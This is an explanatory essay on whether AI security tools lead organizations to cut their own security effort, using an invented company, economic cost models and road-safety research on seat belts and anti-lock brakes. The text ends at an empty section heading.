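# Risk Compensation and Complacency When Organizations Rely on AI Security Tools

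## Why might better security tools lead an organization to do less?

Risk compensation means behaving less carefully because one feels better protected. Economists and psychologists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly in the context of car safety. The same issue now arises in computer security, where organizations have begun to rely on AI security tools for part of their defence. These tools use machine learning or language models to prevent, find, judge or respond to attacks and software flaws. A company that owns one may patch its servers more slowly, hire fewer analysts, or stop reading the warnings that the tool has dismissed. Some of these changes are good management, but others could undo part of the protection the company paid for, or in a bad case all of it.

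### What the tools do, and what they do alone

A security operations centre is the team, in-house or hired, that watches an organization's systems and responds to signs of attack. It works mainly from alerts, which are automated warnings that a login, a file or some network traffic looks wrong. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts by deciding which are real, which are urgent and which they can close. Tier 2 analysts investigate the alerts that remain, and tier 3 analysts look for intruders that no alert has revealed. Most alerts are harmless, so triage consists largely of closing them, and many teams cannot keep up with the volume. Round-the-clock monitoring is among the functions that organizations most often outsource, according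 to *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training institute SANS.

AI is now used at every stage of security work. Endpoint detection software runs on laptops and servers and looks for behaviour typical of an intruder. Email filters hold back suspicious messages. Triage agents assess alerts, and investigation agents collect related evidence. Other tools scan a company's source code for flaws and draft patches.

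How much of this runs without a person's approval depends on the task. Email filters have quarantined messages on their own for decades. Microsoft sells an agent that handles the messages employees report as phishing. Microsoft says it closes the reports it judges harmless on its own and leaves the real ones open for an analyst. That agent is generally available, but the versions for cloud and identity alerts are still in preview. A separate Microsoft function disconnects suspect devices from the network and disables user accounts during an attack. Microsoft gives a confidence level of 99% or higher for these actions and lets staff undo any of them. It recommends full automatic remediation, but even the "semi" setting lets the function act without approval. Google's agent investigates alerts on its own. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey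 and Chakravarty, 2026) reports that it does in 60 seconds what typically took an analyst 30 minutes. Google's automation for containing attacks is still in preview and leaves high-impact actions to people.

Humans keep more control over code repair. OpenAI's *Codex Security* looks for flaws, tries to reproduce them and proposes a patch, but does not change the code. Anthropic's *Claude Security* likewise requires human review and approval for every patch.

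Most organizations seem to give AI security tools less autonomy than the products permit. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a security vendor's survey, 14% of respondents let AI take some remedial actions without human involvement, 70% required approval first and 13% wanted recommendations only. Autonomy was more common in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), another vendor's survey of 250 security staff, where 30% let the tool carry out low-risk actions by itself and a further 13% also allowed medium-risk ones, though nobody granted full autonomy. The surveys worded the question differently, and respondents may not know the answer. In Darktrace's data, 18% of chief information security officers reported high autonomy in their security operations centres, compared with 9% of the threat analysts who work there.

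Besides taking remedial action, a tool working alone also closes alerts. If it disables the wrong account, somebody complains within the hour, but if it closes a real alert as a false alarm, nothing reveals the mistake until the intruder's next move, which may also go unnoticed.

The main argument for waiting less is that attacks have become faster. Microsoft (2026) compares a phishing campaign that took about fourteen days with similar activity a year later that took 85 minutes. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) suggests that organizations grant authority for one kind of action at a time, with a named person answerable for each grant and an expiry date.

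### What counts as effort

Security effort is the money, staff time and attention an organization spends on protecting itself, and the inconvenience it accepts, apart from the tool in question. This definition leaves out the tool because a company's security spending can rise with the price of its tools while its effort falls.

Budget and headcount are the easiest forms of security effort to count. Patching, or installing fixes for known flaws, still takes a lot of labour. In a vendor survey reported by SecurityInfoWatch, 65% of organizations described their handling of vulnerabilities as at least half manual. Checking includes rereading closed alerts and testing that backups work. Training takes time from everyone, and so does everyday caution, such as ringing a supplier before changing its bank details or telling the security team about an odd email. That caution is worth more than it may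 appear. Among Crowley's respondents, 77% said that user reports trigger a response from their team, and 78% said the same of automated alerts from the central log system. Security budgets have no line for everyday caution, so it can shrink for years before anyone notices.

### One company, four explanations

Tarn Freight, an invented company, has 800 employees and four security analysts. It receives 700 alerts a week. At ten minutes each, these take about 117 of the roughly 140 hours the analysts have available. Tarn then buys an AI triage tool, which closes 600 of the alerts as false alarms and passes the other 100 to the analysts, who spend about 17 hours on them. A year later, Tarn spends 100 fewer hours a week on triage and perhaps puts less effort into other precautions too. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

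The best case is efficient substitution, in which an organization correctly understands what a tool does and cuts the effort it has made unnecessary. Tarn's security manager runs the tool alongside the analysts for two months, compares their verdicts, finds that it misses no more real attacks than they do, and stops paying people to repeat its work. The manager makes this cut knowingly and has the figures to support it. An outsider would see hours fall only in triage, or also see them rise elsewhere as the analysts turn to neglected jobs. Tarn could not simply have looked up how well the tool would work, because published evidence is limited. How language-model agents can support reliable first-line triage remains "largely underexplored", according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), and Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small subset of the 87 core studies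 in their review offered evidence from working centres. A manager who skipped the trial and believed the sales brochure might cut the same hours, but would be guessing that the tool could replace the work, even if the guess proved correct.

Risk compensation can involve anyone who has heard about the tool, and it should occur even if the tool is useless, as long as people believe in it. Suppose Tarn's chief executive announces that AI now guards the company. An accounts clerk stops ringing suppliers about changed bank details, and an engineer who used to patch servers within a week now takes a month. The triage tool does neither of those jobs. Both employees know what they have stopped doing, but they may not connect it with the tool, and neither would describe it as a decision about risk. Someone who judges the tool's protection accurately might reasonably trade some of it for convenience.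 An outsider would see a drop in precautions that the tool does not replace, starting when people learned about the tool.

Risk homeostasis is a stronger theory than risk compensation, and one can accept the second without the first. Under risk homeostasis, people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a level they accept, so protection does not reduce risk in the long run. The dispute is over the offset share, the fraction of a measure's expected safety gain that an organization loses because behaviour changes. Suppose Tarn's tool should have cut serious incidents from ten a decade to four, but carelessness brings them back up to six. Tarn expected to avoid six incidents and avoided only four, so the offset share is one third. Risk homeostasis predicts a share of one, and a share above one would mean that the company would have been safer without the tool.

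Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss, and it doesn't require feeling safe. Suppose the vendor promises to pay Tarn up to a million dollars if an attack gets past the tool. The finance director works out that a breach would now cost the company less, and trims the patching budget. People who do this generally know they are doing it, and they tend to be senior enough to see the contracts. However well the tool performs, care would fall when the cover grows and recover when Tarn has to pay more of each loss itself. Economists call it ex ante moral hazard when care slips before an incident, and ex post moral hazard when it slips afterwards, as when an insured company makes little attempt to limit the cost of recovery. In data, both can resemble adverse selection, the tendency of those at higher risk to buy more insurance. If heavily insured companies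 suffer more breaches, the insurance may have made them careless, or they may have bought it because they were already at higher risk.

Buying a tool that comes with no promise of payment does not, strictly speaking, create moral hazard for the company, because the company still bears its own losses. It may create moral hazard for an employee, because an analyst who wrongly closes an alert takes the blame but has an excuse if they followed the tool.

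Automation complacency is insufficient checking of an automated system that usually works, so that people miss its failures. It can develop without anyone deciding to check less. Suppose Tarn requires an analyst to review every alert the tool closes, as 57% of Kohgadai's respondents say their organizations do. At first the analysts read the evidence behind each closure, which takes 20 hours a week for 600 closures at two minutes each. By the third month, after thousands of correct verdicts, they approve each closure in ten seconds, which takes under two hours a week, and they would sincerely say that they check everything. Tarn's records still show that every closure was reviewed. To detect the change, an outsider would have to look at the time stamps, or insert some wrong verdicts and count how many the analysts catch.

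Two related failures are automation bias and deskilling. Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has been doing it. At Tarn, deskilling would show if the tool broke down and the analysts had to handle all 700 alerts themselves. In Crowley's judgement as an experienced practitioner, an analyst who trusts the tool is a bigger danger than a bad tool, though the survey did not measure this.

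### Why a fall in hours can be good or bad

AI security tools already save some organizations a lot of labour. Microsoft reports that St. Luke's University Health Network saves nearly 200 hours a month by letting the triage agent handle false phishing alerts. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes a telecom operator whose AI agents cut human work twelvefold and average detection and response times by 40%. Neither set of figures includes any real attacks that the agents dismissed. The saved hours were unnecessary work if the agents judge alerts as well as the staff did, but cutting them weakens security if the agents reliably miss a type of attack that a person would have caught.

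The work that analysts did before the tool arrived may not have been very effective. Organizations in Kohgadai's survey left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated on average, and Ndichu and colleagues describe overloaded analysts who suppress whole classes of alert or skim by severity. In a security centre like that, even a mediocre tool could do better than the analysts it relieves.

Total effort also depends on how the organization uses the hours it saves. If Tarn's analysts spend their 100 hours hunting for hidden intruders, total effort has not fallen, even though less of it goes to triage. Kohgadai found that 57% of respondents expected AI to change roles without changing headcount and 9% expected headcount to grow, though these are forecasts from a company with a product to sell. If Tarn dismisses two analysts instead, whether the cut is justified depends on what they contributed beyond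 triage, and a simple cost model can make the trade-off exact.

An organization may also do less for reasons unrelated to the tool. The security leaders in Crowley's survey named limits on headcount, hiring freezes and competition for staff as the main constraint on funding their priorities. A company may buy a tool because it cannot hire, and an outsider who sees the new tool and a shrinking team could wrongly conclude that the tool caused the team to shrink.

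Evidence for one explanation is weak evidence for another. Proof that insured companies patch less would show that managers respond to who pays, but not whether an analyst's attention drifts after a tool has given a thousand correct verdicts. Moral hazard is a poor explanation for a pilot overlooking a failing autopilot, because the pilot is on board and bears the loss in full. If employees with better email filters clicked on no more bad links, that would count against risk compensation among employees, but not against complacency among analysts. The remedies also differ. Making a company pay more of its own losses gives the finance director a reason to restore the patching budget, but it does little to help a tired reviewer on a night shift stay attentive.

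Researchers study driving, insurance and aviation because each shows one of these mechanisms more clearly than security does. Governments made seat belts compulsory on known dates and police record road deaths, so researchers can compare driving before and after. An insurance contract states who pays for what, so economists can test whether care changes with the terms. In a flight simulator, experimenters can choose when the automation fails and record who notices. Security is harder to study because companies often keep breaches quiet and adopt tools gradually. Of Crowley's respondents, 79% use AI but only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow, so many managers could not name the date on which their teams began to rely on it. The comparisons are also limited because attackers, unlike icy roads or faulty autopilots, look for places where care has lapsed.

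## When does doing less cancel the benefit of a better tool?

A company that buys a better tool and then reduces its own security effort may still end up safer than before. The outcome depends on how much protection the abandoned effort provided and on whether the company correctly understands what the tool does. Economists have studied such choices since Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker published "Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection" in 1972.

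### Preventing a loss and softening it

Ehrlich and Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller if it happens. For Tarn Freight, the invented company, patching servers is self-protection and keeping tested backups is self-insurance. An AI tool that blocks intruders is also self-protection, while one that cuts an infected laptop off from the network provides some of both.

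Getting better at either preventing harm or limiting its damage makes the other less worthwhile. Ehrlich and Yin (2012) show in *The Problem of the Uninsured* that, with bought insurance held fixed, people who become better at preventing illness should spend less on limiting its damage. Suppose that testing Tarn's backups costs $80,000 a year and would save $2 million in a serious breach. If the yearly chance of a breach is 6.3%, the testing is worth about $126,000 a year and Tarn should pay for it. If a tool halves that chance, the testing is worth about $63,000 a year and Tarn should stop. That decision is sound if the tool really does halve the risk, even though an auditor would see a company that bought AI and neglected its backups.

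Insurance bought from an insurer can either discourage or encourage prevention, according to Ehrlich and Becker, whose equations the blog Healthcare Economist sets out. Cover compensates customers for losses, so they gain less by avoiding them. But if the insurer can observe precautions and charges careful customers less, cover also gives them a reason to be careful. Insurance and prevention can therefore be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, calls this result surprising. A security tool can likewise substitute for effort by taking over the work, or complement it by making the work more productive.

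### One company's best choice

Most later work on how much to spend on security builds on *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). In its model, a company knows how likely a breach is if it spends nothing extra, how much a breach would cost, and how quickly spending reduces that likelihood. The company should keep spending until one more dollar prevents only one dollar of expected loss. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb used to relate spending to the likelihood of a breach, the best amount never exceeds 37% of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing extra, and it is often far less. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that arrive in bursts.

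One of Gordon and Loeb's curves, with a term added for the tool, gives Tarn's yearly chance of a serious breach:

breach probability = (1 − a)v / (αe + 1)

Here v is the chance of a breach if Tarn makes only the bare minimum effort, e is its yearly spending on effort beyond that, α measures how productive that spending is, and a is the share of attacks that the tool stops. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) similarly includes AI in a model of layered defences as a factor that reduces the chance of a miss. Let v be 0.4, α be 0.00001 per dollar and the cost of a breach, L, be $10 million. The first $100,000 of effort then halves the risk, and another $100,000 cuts it to a third of its starting level.

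Tarn wants to minimize the sum of its effort and its expected loss. One more dollar of effort lowers the expected loss by (1 − a)vαL / (αe + 1)², and Tarn should stop when this equals one dollar, which gives

best effort = (√((1 − a)vαL) − 1) / α

Without the tool, (1 − a)vαL is 40. Its square root is about 6.32, so Tarn spends about $532,000 and its risk is 0.4 / 6.32, or 6.3%. With a tool that stops three quarters of attacks, the product falls to 10, Tarn's best level of effort falls to about $216,000, and its risk falls to 3.2%. The table also shows the results if Tarn leaves its effort unchanged and if it overrates the tool. Total cost excludes the price of the tool.

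| Case | Effort per year | Breach risk | Expected loss | Total cost | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | $532,000 | 6.3% | $632,000 | $1,165,000 | – |
| Tool, effort unchanged | $532,000 | 1.6% | $158,000 | $691,000 | 0 |
| Tool, correctly judged | $216,000 | 3.2% | $316,000 | $532,000 | 0.33 |
| Tool stops 75%, Tarn believes 95% | $41,000 | 7.1% | $707,000 | $749,000 | 1.16 |

Tarn could have removed 4.7 percentage points of risk by keeping its effort the same. It removed 3.2, so the offset share is one third. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) defined the same quantity for road safety. In its notation, the actual change in safety equals (1 + f) times the change engineers would expect if nobody altered their behaviour, and the offset share is −f. Evans wanted a neutral name for f because a term like "risk compensation" presumes a cause that cannot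 be established from the number alone.

Tarn's figures support this. The managers recalculated how much effort was worthwhile, saved $316,000 of it and accepted $158,000 more in expected losses, though nobody there felt safer or stopped paying attention. This efficient substitution has a positive offset share, so a positive share alone does not show that an organization made a mistake. For this curve, the share is √(1 − a) / (1 + √(1 − a)) as long as Tarn judges the tool correctly and still finds some effort worthwhile. It is always below one half and is smaller for better tools: about 47% for a tool that stops a fifth of attacks and 24% for one that stops nine tenths. Dynamic versions of the model also allow for this kind of cut in effort. In *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021), a technological shift can lower the best level of security spending.

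The dollar figures should not be taken as typical. Lecture slides from Colorado State University's *Gordon-Loeb Models* note that Gordon and Loeb derived their model without data, and Gordon and Loeb themselves say that no simple procedure exists for finding the probabilities it needs. Their model also leaves out conflicts of interest between senior management and the security chief, which could matter a good deal when someone proposes cutting the security budget because of a new tool.

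### A company that overrates its tool

Suppose 79% of attacks come by email, and the tool stops 95% of those and none of the others. It then stops 75% of all attacks. Tarn's finance director sees 95% in the brochure, takes it for the overall figure, and uses a = 0.95 to calculate the best effort, which comes to about $41,000. The director believes the yearly risk is now 1.4%, but it is 7.1%, which is higher than before Tarn bought the tool.

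For this curve, a tool backfires when the share of attacks that the company believes will get through is smaller than the square of the true share. A quarter of attacks get past Tarn's tool, and the square of a quarter is about 6%, so Tarn ends up worse off than with no tool only if it believes the tool stops more than 94% of attacks. Mediocre tools backfire more easily. A tool that stops half of all attacks backfires once the company believes it stops more than three quarters. A tool that stops more than 84% of attacks can't backfire in this way, because Tarn could abandon all its extra effort and still be safer than it was before it had the tool.

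Tarn would be slow to discover its error. Its total cost, before paying for the tool, has fallen from about $1.16 million to $0.75 million, so the purchase looks like a success. The cost would have been $0.69 million if Tarn had changed nothing else, and $0.53 million if it had judged the tool correctly, but neither figure would appear in its accounts. Tarn would also learn little from experience, because a risk of 7.1% a year means one serious breach about every fourteen years on average. It has a 69% chance of getting through the first five years without any.

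### Full offset without a target for risk

A company can also lose the whole safety benefit of a tool while judging it perfectly. Suppose effort works differently, so that each further dollar removes the same fraction, k, of whatever risk remains:

breach probability = (1 − a)v · exp(−ke)

Spending one more dollar on effort lowers the expected loss by k times the current risk times L. Tarn should stop when that product equals one dollar, which happens when the risk is 1/(kL). This risk does not depend on a, the quality of the tool. With k = 0.000002 and L = $10 million, Tarn's best choice is a risk of 5%. Reaching it takes $1.04 million of effort without the tool and $347,000 with a tool that stops 75% of attacks. Tarn saves $693,000 a year and is exactly as likely to suffer a breach as it was without the tool.

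Tarn's risk returns to 5% after each improvement because its managers cut effort to save money. Sam Peltzman's argument about drivers also rested on costs and benefits, whereas Gerald Wilde proposed that drivers have a fixed level of risk they accept. Tarn's managers have no such fixed level, and if a breach became twice as expensive, they would choose a risk of 2.5%. A tool that stops more than 87.5% of attacks brings the risk below 5% even if Tarn spends nothing on effort. Tarn then has no effort left to cut, so any further improvement makes it safer.

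The two curves differ less than they seem to. Gordon and Loeb's first family of curves raises the denominator αe + 1 to a power β, which the worked example sets to 1. With β = 3 and a tool that stops 75% of attacks, the offset share for a correctly informed company is 61% instead of 33%, and it approaches 100% as β grows. The offset share depends heavily on how fast the returns to effort diminish. Gordon and Loeb chose their curves for simplicity, so a full offset in real data could result from ordinary budgeting, and a partial one would not rule out mistakes.

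### When a tool calls for more effort

In all these cases the tool lowers the value of effort, but Gordon and Loeb show that a fall in vulnerability can also raise it, if a dollar of effort prevents more loss once the system is less vulnerable. In their second family of curves, a dollar makes almost no difference to a very vulnerable system. For one set of their numbers, with a possible loss of $400,000, the best choice is to spend nothing while the chance of a breach is above roughly 70%. If a tool brought that chance down from 90% to 40%, the best amount to spend would rise from nothing to about $42,000. This might describe an old program with so many flaws that fixing a few changes nothing until an AI tool has removed most of the rest.

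A tool that works only if people look after it is probably a more common case. Suppose Tarn's tool stops 75% of attacks if staff tune it and follow up what it finds, at a cost of $350,000 a year, and stops none if they don't. Their time counts as effort because it isn't part of the tool's price. Tarn still spends $216,000 on its other precautions, so its total effort is $566,000, more than the $532,000 it spent without the tool. The tool is still worth having because it halves the risk and cuts the total cost, before the tool's price, from $1.16 million to $882,000. If the tool were free, any upkeep between about $316,000 and $632,000 would make Tarn put in more effort and still leave it better off.

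Cutting effort of this kind is dangerous. If Tarn later stops maintaining the tool and keeps its other precautions at $216,000, its risk rises to 12.6%, twice what it was before it bought anything, because by then the company has reorganized itself around a tool that no longer works.

Follow-up also matters because finding a weakness and dealing with an intruder are different jobs. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender commits to its spending before the attacker reacts. It compares a defender who can invest only in finding flaws with one who can also invest in response. To deter the attacker altogether, the first must spend 3.40 units and the second 2.58. Finding flaws makes a break-in less likely but doesn't shorten one that has begun, and when attacking is cheapest, the best plan puts all the additional money into response.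 An organization that buys an AI scanner and trims its response team might therefore be cutting the work it most needs.

More follow-up isn't always better, though. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* includes a model of alert triage in which staff have limited capacity, and having people review every alert the AI flags does not give the best detection. A company could reasonably cut some human review and still consider the rest essential.

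An AI tool can also raise the need for effort by becoming a target, since a tool that can disable accounts holds permissions an intruder would want. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models firms that give more capable AI systems wider access to their data and operations, which makes a breach more damaging. In the model, the best level of security spending for a given amount of deployment rises with the AI's capability. The model covers business AI in general, and the effect disappears if a firm limits each system to the access its task requires. Many firms apparently don't, since 74% of organizations in a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey that Choi cites gave AI agents more privileges than necessary.

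### Attackers who move

For simplicity, Gordon and Loeb hold the threat constant and assume that a company cannot affect how often others attack it. In practice, attackers can change their methods when a defence starts to work.

At Tarn, 79% of attacks came by email when the company assessed its tool. If attackers learn that email no longer works well and switch to telephone calls and unpatched servers, that share might fall to 53%. The tool would still stop 95% of email attacks, but only half of all attacks. If Tarn had cut its effort to $216,000, the right amount for the old mix of attacks, its risk would return to 6.3%, where it was before the purchase. If it had kept its effort at $532,000, the risk would be 3.2%. If it had assumed that the tool stopped 95% of all attacks and cut its effort to $41,000, the risk would be 14%. Spreading effort over many routes therefore has some value as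 insurance against a change in the mix.

*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models how attackers respond to AI defences. In the model, an attacker's investment in AI makes attacks stronger whatever the defender does, and also erodes the defences the defender has bought. The second effect grows with the amount of AI defence in place, because there is more to erode. Attackers might invest in evasion against a company that is good at detection, and in flooding a company with alerts if it is good at triage. Bono argues that defenders can reduce this erosion by attacking their own systems with AI first, but can't eliminate it, because they have to fix each flaw without disrupting a running system, while attackers can adapt at once.

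Adding a calculating attacker to the model generally raises how much a company should spend. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the original Gordon–Loeb rule underestimates the investment needed over broad ranges of vulnerability, and that a defender's best investment may be as high as the full potential loss, far above the rule's 37% ceiling. The best level of spending can also jump from heavy to zero as vulnerability changes, so a company near such a jump could make a large error by trimming its budget a little at a time.

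### Losses that fall on other firms

Some attackers who give up on one company go to another. Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002), in *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, describe how protecting one terrorist target can push attackers towards more vulnerable ones. Bono applies similar reasoning to AI defence and argues that companies spend too much on outdoing their neighbours and too little on sharing information about attacks, which helps everyone. Bono bases this on the logic of the model but does not derive it formally for a market with many defenders. If the argument is right, part of what Tarn gains from a better tool comes at another haulier's expense, and that haulier gains part of what Tarn loses by relaxing.

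Breaches can also spread between companies, which reverses the incentive. An intruder in Tarn's network may find customers' delivery data or a connection into a supplier's systems. Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, shows that when risks are interdependent, each party invests too little in prevention because it ignores the effect on others. How much one company's lapse harms the others depends on how they are connected. *Security Games with Market Insurance* (2011) cites earlier work by Jack Hirshleifer and Hal Varian that distinguishes systems whose safety depends on the best defender, the weakest defender, or the sum of everyone's efforts. If firms share a network that is only as secure as its weakest member, one firm that overrates its AI tool can undo the others' precautions.

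Suppose a breach at Tarn costs its customers and suppliers $20 million on top of Tarn's own $10 million. Even if Tarn judges its tool correctly, it spends $216,000 on effort, which leaves a risk of 3.2%. The best amount for everyone together would be about $448,000, which would lower the risk to 1.8%. Gordon and colleagues extended the original model to outside harm in 2015. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that they found such harm raises the best investment by at most 37% of the expected outside loss.

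If Tarn believes the 95% figure, the outsiders' expected loss rises from about $1.26 million a year with no tool to $1.41 million, while Tarn's own costs fall by $416,000. Tarn would have no reason to look for a problem, and its customers would not know about it. The savings still exceed the added harm in this example. For Tarn and the outsiders together to be worse off than without the tool, the harm to outsiders would have to reach about $56 million per breach, or less once the tool's price is included.

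## What happened when drivers were given safer cars?

A cost model alone cannot show how large the offset share will be. Since the 1970s, road safety researchers have tried to measure it by watching how people drive with better brakes, belts and airbags, and by recording who died. Their estimates run from roughly zero to more than the whole benefit, and the most famous is close to 100%.

### Peltzman's estimate

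In the mid-1960s the United States began to require safety equipment in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975) that these studies ignored two offsetting effects: buyers would have wanted some of the equipment anyway, and drivers changed their behavior in response to it. He concluded that the offsets were "virtually complete" and that regulation had not reduced road deaths.

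Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, describes how Peltzman used US accident data from 1947 to 1972 to relate the death rate before regulation to income, alcohol, speed, the cost of accidents, the number of young drivers and a time trend. He then projected the death rate forward as if the new rules had never existed. Actual deaths were close to the projection. Fewer people died inside cars than expected, but more pedestrians died, and there were more nonfatal accidents.

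Peltzman argued that safer cars led to more "driving intensity". If a crash is less likely to kill the driver, going fast carries less expected harm, so drivers do more of it. The theory does not predict how much more, and it allows for drivers ending up safer than before. Peltzman based the claim that the offset was complete on data, and it depended heavily on the projection of deaths without the safety equipment. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the equipment, it prevented about 17% of the deaths that would have occurred, and a projection 17% too low would hide the whole benefit.

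Critics challenged the projection. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* calls some of the variables arbitrary and others correlated with one another, and reports that the rebuilt equations were too unstable for prediction. Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, cited other research finding that seat belts and federal standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis in 1984 with nine more years of data and allowances for truck traffic, rural driving and car weight. According to Vrolix, they found that pedestrian and cyclist deaths rose somewhat, but far too little to offset the lives saved inside cars.

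Peltzman once called the lack of any effect on the death rate the result he could put forward "most confidently" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023), but he has since become much less confident. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls the paper "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He still defends the idea that drivers respond to protection, and says the remaining argument is about how much they respond in particular cases. Crandall and Graham's partial offset fits most of the later evidence better than his original estimate does.

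### Wilde's target level of risk

The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde developed the theory of risk homeostasis. In this theory, people have a target level of risk that they are willing to take, and they adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat regulates temperature. If a road feels safer than the target, drivers speed up or take less care. Accidents then rise, and after a delay people notice and become more careful again. According to the theory, a country's accident rate in the long run depends only on its target, so better brakes make no lasting difference. A government could, however, lower the target, for instance by rewarding drivers who avoid crashes.

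The usual example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths dropped sharply, but accident rates returned to their previous level within about a year. In *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*, a debate with Robertson and Pless, Wilde argued that drivers had been unusually careful until they found the change less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people respond to the danger they perceive, but weak evidence that they have a target level of risk. Driving on the right is no more dangerous than on the left once everyone is used to it, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old rate.

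Leonard Evans, who defined the offset for road safety, rejects Wilde's theory outright in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*. Deaths per mile on some rural American roads were more than nine times as high as on urban interstates, and the national rate in 1921 was more than ten times the 1988 rate. Wilde's target is for risk per hour rather than per mile, but Evans argues that no reasonable conversion from miles to hours could come close to eliminating gaps that large.

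Wilde can answer that people's target level of risk changed. He defines the target as the level at which people expect the greatest net benefit, and the benefits of driving vary between roads and decades. But, as the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik objected, nobody has a separate way to measure the target, so Wilde can count a steady accident rate as support for his theory and attribute any change in the rate to a change in the target. The injury researchers O'Neill and Williams also complained that Wilde cited evidence selectively. He cited an article claiming that people drove airbag-equipped cars more aggressively, but left out the many studies that found fewer driver deaths in such cars.

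The theory has some experimental support. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes reports a simulator study in which drivers overcompensated for a change in risk on certain behaviours when the simulator gave them the means to do so. But drivers in a simulator cannot be killed in a crash, and overcompensation on some behaviours does not show that a nation's accident rate stays constant.

### Anti-lock brakes

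Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking during an emergency stop, so the driver can still steer. When they were new, a German engineer forecast that fitting them to every car would reduce serious accidents by 10 to 15%. But German insurers found that cars with the brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them. Evans notes that riskier drivers may have been the ones who bought them. Hoy (2023) treats this as a general problem, since the people who value a safety device most may differ from everyone else before they use it.

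*Improved safety through improved technical measures* (1994) describes how Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. The cabs were otherwise identical. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took bends more sharply, held their lane less accurately and more often forced somebody to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of the taxi company's records, the two groups had similar accident rates overall, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads.

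Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested Wilde's prediction that the brakes would be useless in the long run, and the accident counts were consistent with it. Evans interpreted an earlier report on the same trial differently. The brakes prevented some kinds of crash and seemed to cause others, but the extra crashes were milder, so total harm probably fell, though by less than engineers expected. A trial of one taxi fleet may also be too small to detect a 10% improvement.

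In a study published in 1997, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the way to Oslo airport and matched the recordings to questionnaires from 213 drivers. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for the others, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. The researchers found no difference in speed, perhaps because the traffic was too dense for anyone to go faster. The drivers had not received their brakes at random, so the Oslo study is weaker evidence of cause than the Munich study, but both indicate that drivers used some of the extra braking power for something other than safety.

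Official US evaluations of anti-lock brakes found both benefits and harms. Kahane estimated in 1994 that cars with the brakes had 29% more fatal single-vehicle crashes on dry roads, enough to cancel the benefit in crashes between vehicles. The next year, Hertz and colleagues estimated that the brakes increased fatal rollovers by 60%. In Hertz's 2000 evaluation, the increase in rollovers was the only harmful effect that was still statistically significant, but it was large enough to negate most of the benefit. Insurance claims also showed little difference. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a comparison of 1991 models without the brakes and 1992 models with them. Both had about 8 claims per 100 vehicles, and the average claim was $2,215 for the 1991 models and $2,293 for the 1992 models.

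Risk compensation does not fully explain why anti-lock brakes had a net effect of zero, because part of the loss had other causes. In one early accident, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the pedal vibrate, as it does when the system is working, and took his foot off the brake. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that aspects of the design kept many of them from getting the benefit, even if they knew how the system worked. Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads the brakes made a car 32% less likely to run into the one in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in cars hit from behind could happen without any recklessness, because a car that stops unusually quickly gives the driver behind less time to react.

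The pattern of deaths also differs from Peltzman's. In a 1997 study of General Motors cars, Farmer and colleagues found that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes that killed other road users but raised the risk of crashes fatal to the cars' own occupants by 24%. If drivers were simply driving more aggressively, we would expect more pedestrian deaths too. Perhaps the brakes allowed some drivers to steer around an obstacle, and they then ran off the road.

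### Belts and helmets

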